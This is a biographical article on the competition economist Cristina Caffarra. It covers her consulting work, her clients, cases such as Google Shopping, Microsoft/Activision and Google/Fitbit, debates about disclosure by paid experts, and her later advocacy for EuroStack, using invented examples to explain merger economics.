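# Cristina Caffarra: from competition economist to EuroStack advocate

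## Training, posts and the work of a competition economist

Cristina Caffarra is an Italian economist who worked for about 25 years as a consultant in European competition cases and now campaigns for Europe to build and buy more of its own digital technology. From 2006 to 2022 she headed the European competition practice of Charles River Associates, an American consulting firm. Her clients there and later included Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and she also worked for opponents of Google. She left consulting in 2023. A year later she co-founded EuroStack, a movement for a European supply of digital technology, from chips and cloud services to software and AI.

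*Dr. Cristina Caffarra*, a 2026 speaker biography from Global Data Innovation, lists her current posts. She chairs the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, a non-profit she formed with a group of European technology executives in October 2025. She is an honorary professor at University College London (UCL) and an associate fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists. For 2026 she is a fellow at the European Commission's industry department. She hosts a podcast and an annual conference in Brussels, both called *Escape Forward*.

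### What a competition economist does

A competition economist analyses whether a merger, or the conduct of a powerful company, harms competition. Most of the work arises in two areas of law. In merger control, an authority reviews a planned merger and clears it, clears it with conditions or blocks it. The law on abuse of dominance bars a company with great market power from doing certain things that a smaller one may do, such as shutting out rivals by unfair means. Both kinds of case need a theory of harm, an account of how the merger or practice would hurt competition, and evidence to support it.

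In an invented example, three ferry companies carry 10,000 passengers a week across a strait. Northline carries 3,000, Southline 2,000 and a third company 5,000. Northline wants to buy Southline. Both charge €100 a ticket, and each extra passenger costs them €60, so they make €40 on each one.

Before the merger, Northline considers charging €105. It would earn €45 on every passenger it kept, but 360 of its 3,000 would leave. The other 2,640 would bring in €118,800 a week, €1,200 less than the €120,000 at the old price, so Northline doesn't raise the price.

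Now suppose the two companies have the same owner, and 144 of the 360 passengers who leave Northline (40%) switch to Southline. The owner gets back €40 for each of them, or €5,760 in total. The price rise that would have lost Northline €1,200 on its own now gains the owner €4,560, so the owner has a reason to raise the price.

Market shares would not have shown whether the higher price was profitable, because the merged company carries half the passengers however they switch. If Southline sailed only at night, and just 5% of the passengers Northline loses would accept that, those 18 people would bring back €720. That is less than €1,200, so the higher price would still be unprofitable.

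Economists call the 40% (or the 5%) the diversion ratio. Market shares give a first estimate. Southline carries 2,000 of the 7,000 passengers who do not use Northline, so the estimate is 29%. Much of the work in a merger case is improving that estimate, using passenger surveys, for example, or records of where people went in the week when a Northline ship broke down. The merging companies may argue that the merger cuts the cost of each crossing, which would push fares down, or that the third company would add sailings if fares rose. The authority's economists then have to decide how much of this to believe.

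A predicted price rise does not always decide whether a merger is approved, either. In *What Should Europe's "Do Something!" Moment Mean for Competition?*, Caffarra (2025) called it unsurprising that fewer mobile operators lead to higher prices for consumers. But she was not much troubled that Britain approved the merger between Vodafone and Three on the basis of promised investment, as long as someone monitors the promises.

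In dominance cases, economists use similar data to answer a different question. They use the term self-preferencing when a platform favours its own service over rivals that depend on the platform. The usual example is a search engine that ranks its own shopping service first. An economist working for the rivals would try to measure how many visitors they lost and whether the loss weakened them as competitors, while one working for the platform might argue that users liked the result. Such cases take years, which is partly why the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022 to set rules in advance for the largest digital platforms.

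Much of what a consultant does in these cases never becomes public. A company planning a takeover asks in private whether an authority is likely to object, and the economist may advise it to sell a business first or drop the deal. The client pays for this advice and can ignore it.

Once a review opens, the economist also submits papers to the authority on the client's behalf. The papers go into the case file, and the authority's own economists can ask for the data and redo the calculations. Disney's $71.3 billion purchase of most of 21st Century Fox went through such a review. CRA's *Disney/21st Century Fox* names Caffarra as leader of the team that advised Fox in the proceedings. The European Commission approved the deal with conditions on 6 November 2018.

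Caffarra gave economic advice before the Commission and national authorities and testified as an expert witness before European and national courts, according to Bruegel's *Cristina Caffarra*, a profile by the Brussels think tank. An expert witness signs a report, an expert for the other side answers it, and in English courts barristers can cross-examine both. English procedural rules also put the expert's duty to the court above any duty to the party that pays. The American Antitrust Institute's *Cristina Caffarra* names some of the courts she worked before, including the General Court in Luxembourg, the High Courts in London and Dublin, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal and a competition tribunal in South Africa. The institute groups "advice and testimony" together, however, so it is unclear which of these courts she testified in.

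### From Oxford to CRA and Keystone

Caffarra holds a master's degree and a doctorate in economics from Oxford University, according to the OECD's *Cristina Caffarra*, a 2023 speaker biography. Her biographies omit the dates of these degrees. She then worked for research institutions in Italy and at Oxford, according to the American Antitrust Institute, which does not name them.

Caffarra's consulting career is usually put at 25 years. If that is about right and the count ends with her departure in 2023, she began in the late 1990s, roughly eight years before joining CRA. Her only recorded employer in those years is Lexecon Ltd, an economics consultancy where she was a director. The only source for this is an undated biography, Competition Policy International's *Cristina Caffarra*.

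Caffarra entered the field at a good time. In 2002 EU judges annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions within a few months, largely because they found the economic analysis unsound, and in 2003 the Commission created the post of chief competition economist. These events were part of a wider change that practitioners call the "more economic approach", under which authorities were to look more at the likely effects of a deal or practice and less at its legal form. Caffarra's own podcast, Escape Forward, describes her as one of the original proponents of that approach in Europe, which is consistent with the timing. She has since become a critic of how European authorities practise competition economics.

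According to her author page at ProMarket, the University of Chicago's publication on competition policy, Caffarra led European competition work at CRA from 2006 to 2022, with a team of more than 100 economists in London, Brussels, Munich and Paris. Her formal title was vice president and head of the European competition practice. At a consulting firm, a vice president is a senior professional, closer to a partner at a law firm than to a deputy chief executive. Other biographies give her time as head as "over 10", 15, 17 or "over 20" years. The dates allow for about 16, and the highest figure may include earlier consulting work.

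The practice extended well beyond mergers. IBA's *Speaker details*, a biography for an International Bar Association conference in April 2019, also lists bundling and tying (selling products only together, or for less when bought together), rebates, price discrimination, collusion between competitors and the calculation of damages. Caffarra directed and coordinated the analyses, some theoretical and some built on company data. *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication, named her Economist of the Year at its 2013 awards, as the American Antitrust Institute noted when she joined its advisory board.

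The institute's staff and advisers page lists her as a senior consultant to CRA, not the head of its practice. She may have changed roles shortly before she left, but the page gives no date for the post, and her other biographies do not include it.

On 7 July 2022 Keystone announced that Caffarra would become a managing partner and lead its European operations (Keystone, 2022). Greg Richards and Marco Iansiti, a Harvard Business School professor, founded the American consultancy in 2003. By 2022 it had about 150 professionals in the United States and had served technology clients in Europe for a decade without an office there. Caffarra was to build the European practice with a team of competition economists in London, Brussels and Rome.

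She said she joined Keystone because the work had changed. In digital markets, she argued, "traditional antitrust skills alone" were no longer enough. Authorities such as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had begun to employ data and computer scientists alongside lawyers and economists, and the consultants who faced them needed the same mix. Keystone's academic experts included computer scientists and business strategists. She gave this explanation in a press release, where a new partner would be expected to promote the firm, but it is consistent with her argument in articles that authorities cannot judge a large digital platform one market at a time.

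The short partnership ended in 2023, when Caffarra left Keystone, according to ProMarket, which does not give a reason. Her later biographies do not show her joining another consultancy. By late 2024 Project Liberty's *Cristina Caffarra*, a speaker page for a conference in Washington, described her as an independent commentator who was "mostly writing, speaking and convening". EuroStack soon took up much of that time. She was acting chair of the foundation's board at its launch in October 2025, as the EuroStack Initiative's *A foundation to BUILD* records, and chair by 2026. The post seems to be unpaid, since nobody receives payment for advocacy on the initiative's behalf, according to its *Who We Are* page.

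### Academic and advisory posts

Caffarra held academic titles alongside her consulting career, but they were never her main employment. The 2019 conference biography lists lecturing in competition economics but no university title. The American Antitrust Institute called her a visiting professor at UCL while she was still at CRA, and the 2023 OECD biography, from her time at Keystone, lists her as an honorary professor. The visiting title therefore probably dates from between 2019 and 2023, though such biographies are not a reliable guide to exact dates.

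British universities give the title of honorary professor to people who work mainly elsewhere but contribute to teaching or research, which Caffarra does through lectures. Unlike an ordinary professorship, it normally carries no salary. It also differs from an honorary degree, which recognises distinction and carries no duties. Her associate fellowship at CEPR is also an affiliation. CEPR's fellows keep their jobs at universities and other institutions and contribute to its papers and meetings.

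Her larger role at CEPR was as co-founder of its Research and Policy Network on Competition Policy, which she started in June 2021 with Greg Crawford, an economist at the University of Zurich. The network brings academics and enforcers together to discuss decisions and research. CEPR explained in a notice about a change of leadership in March 2022 that companies with a stake in competition cases sponsor research that favours their side, and that the network was meant to give academics and officials a place to assess such work, under strict rules on disclosing interests. Caffarra was at that time running a practice that companies paid for economic arguments, which gave her an unusually close view of the problem and also made her an obvious person for the disclosure rules to cover.

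Under the new arrangement, Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist of the Commission, became director. Rod Sims, then head of Australia's competition authority, became chair of the steering committee, and Crawford joined Caffarra as a vice-chair. Later biographies of Caffarra list her as the network's deputy director or deputy chair, and several use a different name for it, the Competition Research Policy Network.

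She has also served on the editorial board of the *European Competition Law Journal* and the advisory board of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*. She has an advisory role at the American Antitrust Institute, which argues for stronger antitrust enforcement in the United States.

The 2026 fellowship is the best documented of these posts, because the appointing body publishes the list. The European Commission's *GROW Fellowship Programme* names Caffarra, with UCL as her institution, among ten economists for the year, including Gianmarco Ottaviano of Bocconi University and Isabela Manelici of the London School of Economics. Each year the Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (DG GROW) invites economists to apply and appoints some to support its analysis and policy making. Fellows give expert advice but do not become Commission officials.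 Several from the 2023 group also wrote papers, on subjects such as stress tests for supply chains.

DG GROW's fellows advise on trade, innovation and the single market, and on industrial policy, government action to build up chosen industries, for example through public purchasing or funding. The Commission's competition department, not DG GROW, handles merger control and abuse of dominance.

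## Expert work for and against large technology companies

Caffarra worked for Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and against Google and Facebook. She gave roughly this account in a 2022 call hosted by The Capitol Forum, an American news service on competition policy (*Transcript of Conference Call with Dr. Cristina Caffarra*). She said her clients against Google and Facebook included governments as well as companies.

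### Clients and cases

The fullest list of Caffarra's clients, in her 2023 OECD biography, includes Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Uber, Visa, Samsung, the broadcaster Sky and the cable and telecoms group Liberty Global. Her 2019 IBA biography lists the subjects of a few assignments, including payment schemes for Visa, online retailing for Amazon and ride-hailing for Uber.

Her work against Google covered search, the Android operating system and advertising. According to the OECD biography, she advised on all the European Commission's Google investigations, and on local search and advertising technology in the EU, France, Britain and the United States. She also advised American state attorneys general on their complaints. Groups of states sued Google in 2020 and 2021 over search, advertising technology and its app store, but the biography does not specify which suits she worked on.

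None of her biographies names a private client in the Google work. Google's opponents ranged from small price-comparison sites to Microsoft, which complained to the Commission in 2011 and withdrew its complaints in 2016. Working against Google could therefore mean working for another large technology company. Even less is public about her Facebook work.

The OECD biography also lists these mergers, by the jurisdiction in which she advised:

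| Jurisdiction | Mergers |
|---|---|
| EU | Microsoft/Activision, Microsoft/Nuance, Amazon/MGM, Liberty Global/Telefónica UK, Liberty Global/Vodafone Deutschland, LSEG/Refinitiv, Boeing/Embraer, Fox/Disney |
| UK | VMO2/TalkTalk, Amazon/Deliveroo, Uber/Autocab, Sabre/Farelogix, PayPal/iZettle |
| US | Uber/Postmates, Uber/Drizly, Spirit/Frontier |

The biography puts all the deals in "the last three years", but the Commission approved Disney's purchase of Fox in 2018, so part of the list was probably out of date. Some of the deals failed. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked Sabre's purchase of Farelogix in April 2020, and Boeing abandoned its deal with Embraer the same month. The biography also does not identify her client in each deal. Where the buyer was a company from her client list, it was probably the client. There is no similar evidence for PayPal/iZettle or Spirit/Frontier.

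Caffarra's clients included Apple and Amazon as well as opponents of Google. Her biography lists the Commission's cases on Apple's App Store and on Amazon's use of sellers' data and its self-preferencing, and she presumably advised the two companies in them. If so, she worked with opponents of self-preferencing by Google and with Amazon when it was accused of the same practice. These positions are compatible, because self-preferencing can shut out rivals on one platform and do little harm on another. Her client list is therefore little evidence of what she thought of the practice.

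### Google Shopping

The best-known case on self-preferencing began with complaints from price-comparison sites. These sites show what different shops charge for a product and usually earn money when a visitor clicks through to a shop. Many of their visitors came from Google, which ran its own comparison service.

In its decision of 27 June 2017, the Commission described how Google combined two practices. Google put its own service in a prominent box at or near the top of the results page, with pictures and prices. It left rival sites among the ordinary results, where its algorithms tended to push them down, and exempted its own service from those algorithms. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared only on the fourth page.

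The Commission found that the top ordinary search result drew about 35% of clicks on such results, and the first result on page two about 1%. Under its theory of harm, rivals that ranked lower lost visitors they could not replace from other sources, so they earned less from shops and had less to spend on improving their sites, and shoppers ended up with less choice. The Commission reported that after the practices began, traffic to Google's service rose 45-fold in Britain, while traffic to certain rivals there suddenly fell by 85%.

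Google replied that the box was an improvement that users liked, and that the comparison sites had lost visitors because shoppers now went directly to marketplaces such as Amazon. The economists therefore had to work out how much of the fall in traffic would have happened anyway.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Infederation Limited v Google LLC* (2025) describes the decision and appeals that followed. The Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in 13 national markets and fined it €2.42 billion. On 10 November 2021 the EU's General Court upheld almost all of the decision, annulling only the finding that the conduct could also harm competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024 but held, with consequences for later cases, that a dominant company does not break the law merely by treating its own products better than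 those of rivals. The circumstances have to show that it departed from normal competition.

The rivals' claims for damages have taken longer still. Infederation, the company behind the British comparison site Foundem, sued Google in June 2012, and three other groups followed. In 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal had to decide which findings in the Commission's 243-page decision were binding on it. Google argued that the detailed evidence behind the main findings was not binding, which would have let its experts contest much of that evidence again. The tribunal rejected the distinction as artificial. The Foundem claim was still going in February 2026, when the tribunal dealt with Google's request that Foundem's two founders, its only factual witnesses, replace their statements (*Infederation Ltd v Google Inc and Others*, 2026). Google alleged that the statements broke the rules for witnesses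 or an earlier order on the scope of expert evidence.

In her work on search, Caffarra was on the side opposed to Google, according to the American Antitrust Institute. Her biographies do not specify what analysis she did on Google Shopping or whether it influenced the Commission's decision. In 2022 she called the theory of harm good but doubted that comparison shopping should have been the Commission's priority.

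### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, for $68.7 billion. Opponents feared that Microsoft would keep Activision's games off competing services. Sony, whose PlayStation outsold the Xbox, was the most vocal opponent.

Economists test such a fear by comparing what the merged company would lose by withholding a product with what it would gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Activision would earn €40 in profit from each of 1,000 PlayStation owners over the life of their console. The merged company would lose €40,000 by withdrawing the game from PlayStation. If 100 of those owners bought an Xbox instead, and each was worth €200 to Microsoft, it would gain only €20,000. Withdrawal would be profitable only if more than 200 switched.

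This calculation, known as vertical arithmetic, changed the course of the British review. In February 2023 the CMA provisionally found that withholding *Call of Duty* from PlayStation would be profitable. In March, with better data on what the game's players bought, it concluded that the strategy would lose money under any plausible scenario, and it dropped the concern about consoles. Caffarra had said in her call with The Capitol Forum the previous summer that she was sceptical about vertical arithmetic, among other techniques.

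That left cloud gaming, in which games run on distant servers and players stream them to whatever device they have. The CMA estimated that Microsoft already had 60–70% of the world market, and Microsoft also owned Windows and a large network of data centres. Because the market was small, Microsoft would give up little revenue by withholding games from rival services, and it might gain a lead they could never close.

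The Commission had a similar worry but reached the opposite decision. The CMA blocked the merger on 26 April 2023, and the Commission approved it on 15 May. Microsoft had offered free ten-year licences that would let European players stream the Activision games they owned through any cloud service. The Commission thought this solved the problem and even improved on the existing situation, since Activision had not been offering its games for streaming. The CMA thought such promises were too narrow, partly because they did not properly cover subscription services with many games, and it did not want to spend a decade supervising the terms of trade in a young market. The disagreement was therefore mostly about remedies, and economic models are less helpful for assessing remedies than for analysing prices.

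Microsoft appealed against the British decision and submitted expert evidence. In *Microsoft Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority*, the Competition Appeal Tribunal provisionally admitted that evidence. The tribunal registry's summary does not name the experts. Before the main hearing, Microsoft changed the deal so that Ubisoft, a French publisher, would get the cloud streaming rights outside Europe for 15 years' worth of Activision games. The CMA approved the new version on 13 October 2023.

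According to her OECD biography, Caffarra worked on the Microsoft/Activision merger in the EU review. She was almost certainly on Microsoft's side, since her entry in CEPR's *Members Disclosures*, a page from April 2023 or later, lists Microsoft among her recent clients but neither Activision nor Sony. As with Google Shopping, her biographies do not record what she argued or whether the Commission relied on it.

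### Evidence in court

Only Caffarra's biographies connect her with particular courts, and they give no case names or dates. There is therefore no judgment to consult on how a court treated her evidence, though judges often explain why they preferred one economist to another. According to the clearest biography, on ProMarket, she gave expert evidence in litigated cases before the General Court in Luxembourg and, in London, the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal. It is unclear whether she testified in Dublin or South Africa. The American Antitrust Institute calls the South African body the "Competition Appeals Tribunal", but the country has no body by that name. It has a Competition Tribunal and a Competition Appeal Court.

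Advising and testifying differ in practice. In *Sasol Limited Engen Limited Petronas International Corporation Limited and Sasol Oil* (2006), the Competition Tribunal of South Africa blocked a fuel merger after 19 days of hearings. Caffarra was not a witness in the case. Another 15 people submitted written statements but did not testify. The tribunal read their statements but gave them less weight because nobody had cross-examined the people who made them.

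British judges have criticised economists who did testify. Royal Mail and BT sued the truck maker DAF over a cartel that had lasted 14 years. DAF's expert found no reliable evidence that the cartel had raised prices, while the claimants' expert found a substantial effect. In February 2023, after a 25-day trial, the Competition Appeal Tribunal put the increase at 5%. Competition Bulletin's *The Trouble with Economists* (2023) discussed the tribunal's concern that the experts' judgment calls so consistently favoured their own clients. Charles River Associates reported in December 2025 that a toy start-up, Cabo Concepts, had proved that an established rival abused its dominance. But the estimate of the damage by Cabo's economist did not convince the court, because it rested on a purely hypothetical scenario.

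### What a paid economist can credibly say

Caffarra has harshly criticised her own profession. She told The Capitol Forum that economists had learned there was a lot of money in supplying lawyers with "useful narratives", and that much of their work in competition cases had become advocacy that "pretends to be scientific and objective". She said that even an economist who believes an argument should expect others to treat it with scepticism and test it. Keystone had announced her appointment three weeks earlier, so she was still in the business she was criticising.

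This kind of bias can arise without anyone lying. In the ferry merger described earlier, raising the price is profitable if more than about 8% of the passengers Northline loses switch to Southline. A passenger survey might put the figure at 5%, while data from the week when a ship broke down might put it at 15%. Both methods are respectable, so the companies' economist can submit the survey and defend it fully without mentioning the other figure.

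Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the harshest criticism in a September 2024 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks for the Fordham Competition Law Institute*. He said that millions of dollars meant to discourage enforcement were flowing into universities and turning experts into advocates. In one example, an appeal court relied on a professor's study without knowing that the defendants had paid the professor. The study did not disclose the payment, and the ruling became binding precedent. Kanter compared these practices to the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking.

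Much of that criticism does not apply to a consultant who names the client. Kanter objected to advocacy that passes for independent expertise. He did not object to open advocacy and accepted that people paid to argue a position are not necessarily wrong. Caffarra was open to his objection mainly because she also appeared in public as an honorary professor and as an officer of a CEPR research network.

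Defenders of paid expertise can point to cross-examination and disclosure as safeguards. Cross-examination is the stronger, since the opposing side has the money and the motive to find a missing figure. Even then, judges struggle. Davies and Nilausen (2023) observed in *The Role of Testifying Economists in Competition Litigation* that economists often testify on nearly the whole subject of a case. Davies had by then moved from a consultancy to membership of the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which has since adopted a practice direction on expert evidence. Mazzarotto, Nilausen and colleagues (2026), who are consultants themselves, asked in *Reflections on the Competition Appeal Tribunal's Expert Practice Direction on economic evidence* how the tribunal could better tell reliable analysis from unreliable, whatever the cause of the faults. The question is fair, because independent experts can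 also miscalculate.

Most of the cases listed in Caffarra's biographies were before authorities, where officials can recalculate an economist's figures but no barrister questions the economist. Articles and conference panels have neither check, so their audiences depend on disclosure.

In 2020 the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton published papers on the antitrust case against large technology companies without stating in them that she advised Apple and Amazon. George DeMartino, who studies ethics in economics, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that she should have disclosed this in the papers, but added that he was not criticizing her integrity. The journalist David Dayen noted that she had disclosed the work on a panel, and thought the larger problem was that two consulting firms, Compass Lexecon and Charles River Associates, had ten former chief economists of the Antitrust Division on their payrolls.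 Caffarra ran Charles River's European practice at the time.

Three years later the Commission chose Scott Morton as its chief competition economist. She had recently advised Microsoft on the Activision deal, according to Imperial College London's *Top US economist under fire taking EU job*. Cyprus Mail's *France's Macron slams hire of US economist for EU antitrust role* (2023) reported that Emmanuel Macron and the leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament objected to her nationality as well as her clients. Bruegel's *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton* defended her, but she withdrew within days. A rule against hiring anyone with such clients would also have excluded Caffarra and many of the people who know these companies best.

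Caffarra favours fuller disclosure. She told The Capitol Forum that she was "quite religious" about it, and she objected to economists who say only that they work for and against big companies and are therefore unbiased. The European consumer organisation BEUC later took the same position. Its *Concerns about lack of transparency in competition policy discourse* (2025) asked the Commission's competition department to require speakers at its events to state who had paid them on the issue under discussion. The letter argued that saying one has represented "both sides" is too vague to count as disclosure.

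By that standard her disclosures are good but uneven. Her CEPR entry names seven companies from the previous three years: Amazon, Apple, Liberty Global, Microsoft, Nexi, Uber and Virgin Media. That is more informative than the "numerous clients" common in the trade. But it leaves out the state attorneys general, whom she was advising on Google, according to her OECD biography from about the same time. Another member of the network, Joshua Gans, did list the attorney general of Texas. When Channel 4 News interviewed her for *'Google owns entire tech supply chain', says digital competition expert* (2023), its introduction mentioned regulators, Microsoft and Apple but not the clients she had advised against Google, who were the most relevant to the discussion. She may have mentioned them on air.

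Even when a consultant fully discloses her clients, her audience knows only that it should discount what she says, not by how much. She cannot publish confidential analysis that a client decided not to submit. Her claims are most credible when others can check them or when they go against her clients' interests. Caffarra sometimes argued against her clients' interests. In July 2022, the month the CMA opened its review of the Microsoft-Activision merger, she named Microsoft as a client and then argued that authorities had been far too lenient on mergers.

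Her disclosures on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) are harder to use because they conflict. According to her 2023 OECD biography, she was "advising multiple parties" on the law's implementation before the Commission. At that stage, this advice could have been about how a platform should comply or what its rivals should ask for. Her undated contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, says she "has not assisted any client on issues related to DMA implementation". It also lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as clients of the past three years and says the publication does not pay her for articles.

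Read literally, the two statements contradict each other unless they use "implementation" in different senses. The denial is not limited to a particular period, so a change in her work between the two dates would not reconcile them. Neither page explains the discrepancy, and Caffarra does not appear to have clarified it publicly.

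## Public arguments about competition policy

Caffarra now attacks the "more economic approach" that she helped to establish. In *Trump 2.0 Will Challenge the European "Competition Safe Spaces"*, Caffarra (2024) recalled that around 2000 she and other new consultants urged authorities to judge cases only by efficiency and the effect on consumers, leaving out other public interests because economists had no method for weighing them. She now calls this "an extremely effective lobbying exercise", which in her view peaked in December 2008, when Damien Neven, then the Commission's chief competition economist, used her conference to announce new guidance on abuse of dominance.

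She described her own skill in those years as finding a plausible defence for conduct that looked harmful. For example, she might argue that a merger of direct rivals would make them more efficient, or that an exclusive contract would help competition. She still thinks such defences are sometimes right, but she argued that they ignore who gets the gains and that consultants wrongly present them as politically neutral.

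In Parramore's *Top Antitrust Expert*, an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking from about late 2022, Caffarra describes how the consensus weakened. At a meeting in Washington in late 2015, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and the banker Peter Orszag presented evidence that American markets were becoming more concentrated and profit margins were rising. The competition specialists in the room disputed the measurements. Caffarra did not say which side she took. In 2019 she began advising American state attorneys general on Google, and in 2020 she campaigned publicly against one of Google's mergers.

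### Google and Fitbit

In November 2019 Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which made fitness trackers and smartwatches, for $2.1 billion. Caffarra and Tommaso Valletti wrote against the deal in March 2020. In July they and five others published *Europe must not rush Google-Fitbit deal* in Politico. One of the five was Francesca Bria, who later led a separate EuroStack project.

That autumn, 17 economists made the fullest version of the argument in *Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers* (Bourreau, Caffarra and colleagues, 2020), which urged the Commission to block the deal. Google already knew a great deal about people's ages, interests and movements, and Fitbit would add a continuous record of their heart rate, sleep and exercise. The economists thought the combined data would be worth most outside advertising, because it could predict who was likely to fall ill. Google could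 sell those predictions to insurers or offer insurance itself, as its sister company Verily had just announced it would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer charges everyone €100 a month. Half its customers are healthy and cost it €60 each, and the other half cost €140 each, but it cannot tell them apart. A competitor with Google's predictions could offer the healthy customers insurance for €95. Each would save only €5, and the competitor would keep €35. The first insurer would then have to charge its remaining customers at least €140 or drop them.

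If several insurers had equally good data, competition would push the price for healthy customers down towards €60. The economists complained that no rival could match Google's other data, so Google would keep most of the gain. But the unhealthy customers in the example pay €140 with or without competition.

The economists also expected Google to weaken rival smartwatch makers. Most smartwatches other than Apple's needed Google's Android to work with a phone. Google could sell Fitbits below cost, reward insurers for promoting them, or make rival watches connect less well. It could also demand rivals' health data in return for a good connection. A more distant worry was that watches might become a new way of using the internet, from which a competitor to Android could develop. Google would then have a reason to make its own watch software the standard, much as Microsoft had fought the Netscape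 browser to protect Windows.

Google had offered not to use Fitbit data for advertising, but Bourreau and colleagues thought this would achieve little. The promise did not cover insurance, and outsiders would struggle to check that Google kept it. If even some Fitbit users agreed to share their data, Google could learn which interests and movements went with poor health, then apply those patterns to people who had never worn a Fitbit. The economists listed tougher conditions, including a ban on combining Fitbit's data with Google's for insurance, but doubted that anyone could police them and concluded that "a bad merger with bad remedies remains a bad merger for society."

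They admitted that they had no direct evidence. They relied on Google's many investments in health and on a new economic model of such mergers. Two of the model's four authors, Zhijun Chen and Chongwoo Choe, were also among the 17. The model did not always support a ban, since in some circumstances the merged company competed so hard for certain customers that the merger produced a net gain.

The paper opens with a note disclosing that none of its authors was advising a party to the deal or being paid for the paper. The note lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among Caffarra's clients on other matters, and adds that an opponent of Google in the case was a client of CRA, though not of hers. This is more than most such papers disclose, and naming Apple was useful to readers because it competed with Fitbit. But the note omits the attorneys general whom Caffarra had begun advising on Google a year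 earlier, even though it mentions competition authorities that other authors had advised.

The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on 17 December 2020. According to its *Mergers* (2020), the Commission agreed that Fitbit's data could strengthen Google in advertising and that Google might make rival watches work less well with Android. It also feared that Google would cut off health start-ups that used Fitbit's data. It did not accept that Google would come to dominate digital health, because the sector was young, many companies were active in it and Fitbit had few users. It left privacy to data protection law.

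Google made these promises for ten years:

- It would not use the health data of Fitbit users in the European Economic Area for advertising, and would store that data separately.
- Those users could refuse to let other Google services use it.
- Other health apps would keep free access to Fitbit data if users consented.
- Rival watches would keep free access to the Android functions they needed.

The Commission may extend the advertising promise by up to ten more years. A trustee with access to Google's records monitors all the promises, which partly met the economists' complaint about enforcement. But apart from the users' right to refuse, nothing in the package stopped Google from combining the data for insurance. Google completed the purchase in January 2021. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* described the length of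 the access promise as unprecedented.

In March 2021, Pierre Régibeau, then the Commission's chief competition economist, answered the critics in *Why I agree with the Google-Fitbit decision* (Régibeau, 2021). He first argued that if the Commission blocked the deal, Google would still enter the market for health trackers, only later. He also argued that Fitbit held just 5% to 10% of the smartwatch market, that its data were not unique and had not been shown to be especially valuable, and that nobody had produced evidence that combining them with Google's data would give Google a decisive advantage.

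Régibeau also asked why merger control should stop Google alone from using health data to set insurance prices. A society that objects to the practice can forbid it for everyone. Dutch insurers, for example, must already charge all customers the same premium for a given basic health policy. The reply is strong because a general rule would also protect the unhealthy customers whom competition does not help.

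Finally, he argued that the Commission must prove that harm is more likely than not, so it cannot block a merger over an unlikely harm, however serious. He thought judges would almost certainly have overturned a ban, and that imposing one would have been "an abuse of power".

The Commission was stricter about some concerns than others. Régibeau conceded that the Commission could not properly estimate whether Google would gain by making rival watches work less well, yet it demanded a ten-year promise not to do so. A company that offers a promise is unlikely to challenge it in court, so weak evidence matters less than it would for a ban.

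Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit* criticised the 254-page decision for a different reason, arguing that the Commission had missed a chance to examine phones, watches, apps and advertising together as one "ecosystem". Caffarra later argued on ProMarket that this kind of analysis was still at an early stage, and that regulators fell back on traditional theories of harm because judges were more likely to accept them. Her explanation is close to Régibeau's point about the courts, but she concluded that regulators should organise the missing research.

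### Business models and the Digital Markets Act

Caffarra told Parramore that she had introduced the study of business models to competition policy in a 2019 article. Her idea was that economists can work out which abuses to expect from a platform by looking at how it makes money. Amazon may gain little by recommending its own battery over a Duracell, because it earns a commission on the Duracell too, and it could lose the customer if its own battery is bad. A company funded by advertising earns no such commission. It makes money by steering visitors to its own pages, so Caffarra expects it to favour itself, usually with harmful results.

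Caffarra opposed a general ban on self-preferencing and preferred the British plan to write separate rules for each company. She also wanted regulators to inspect the algorithms, because Amazon's description of its own incentives might be untrue.

This theory is more favorable to Amazon, which she had advised, than to Google, which she had worked against. She mentioned the Amazon work in the interview, and her argument doesn't depend on that work, since a regulator could compare Amazon's profit on each battery. A bigger problem is that Amazon also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from sellers who pay for prominent placement. By her own reasoning, that part of its business deserves the same suspicion as Google.

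In 2021, she and Fiona Scott Morton published an early guide to the proposed DMA on VoxEU, CEPR's policy site. By the time of the interview, the DMA was law, and she expected it to achieve little. Because its rules are general, each company could argue that they did not fit its business and take every dispute to court.

*Antitrust Undone* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, defends the older method of judging each practice after the fact. Since 1977, American courts have rejected suits that fail to show harm to competition, except in cases of explicit collusion. Caffarra's own battery example supports this method.

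She answered that such cases come too late. She told Parramore that Google moved its search monopoly from computers to phones while the Commission spent years on Google Shopping. In her view, the damage was done by the time the Commission turned to Android in 2015.

Her own remedy at the time was to stop more mergers. She said that "we've stopped almost nothing" in 25 years, and that she had never seen a convincing study of the efficiencies that merging companies promise. She was especially worried about what she called reverse killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a product, keeps it, and drops its own attempt to build one. In an ordinary killer acquisition, the company buys a rival product to suppress it.

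Her example was Meta's purchase of Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. Meta had been interested in making its own, so without the deal there might have been two such apps. She disclosed "some involvement" in the case. In early 2023 an American judge refused to stop the deal, finding too little evidence that Meta would have built its own app. The Fitbit critics had also found how hard it is to prove a theory about products a company might have made.

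### From enforcement to industrial policy

In October 2023 Caffarra was still asking for a broader competition policy, but she no longer expected rules for technology companies to improve the economy. In *Europe's Tech Regulation Is Not an Economic Policy* (Caffarra 2023), she called the DMA a positive step but complained that nobody had explained what success would look like. She quoted a senior competition official: "I would be happy just to get the process right."

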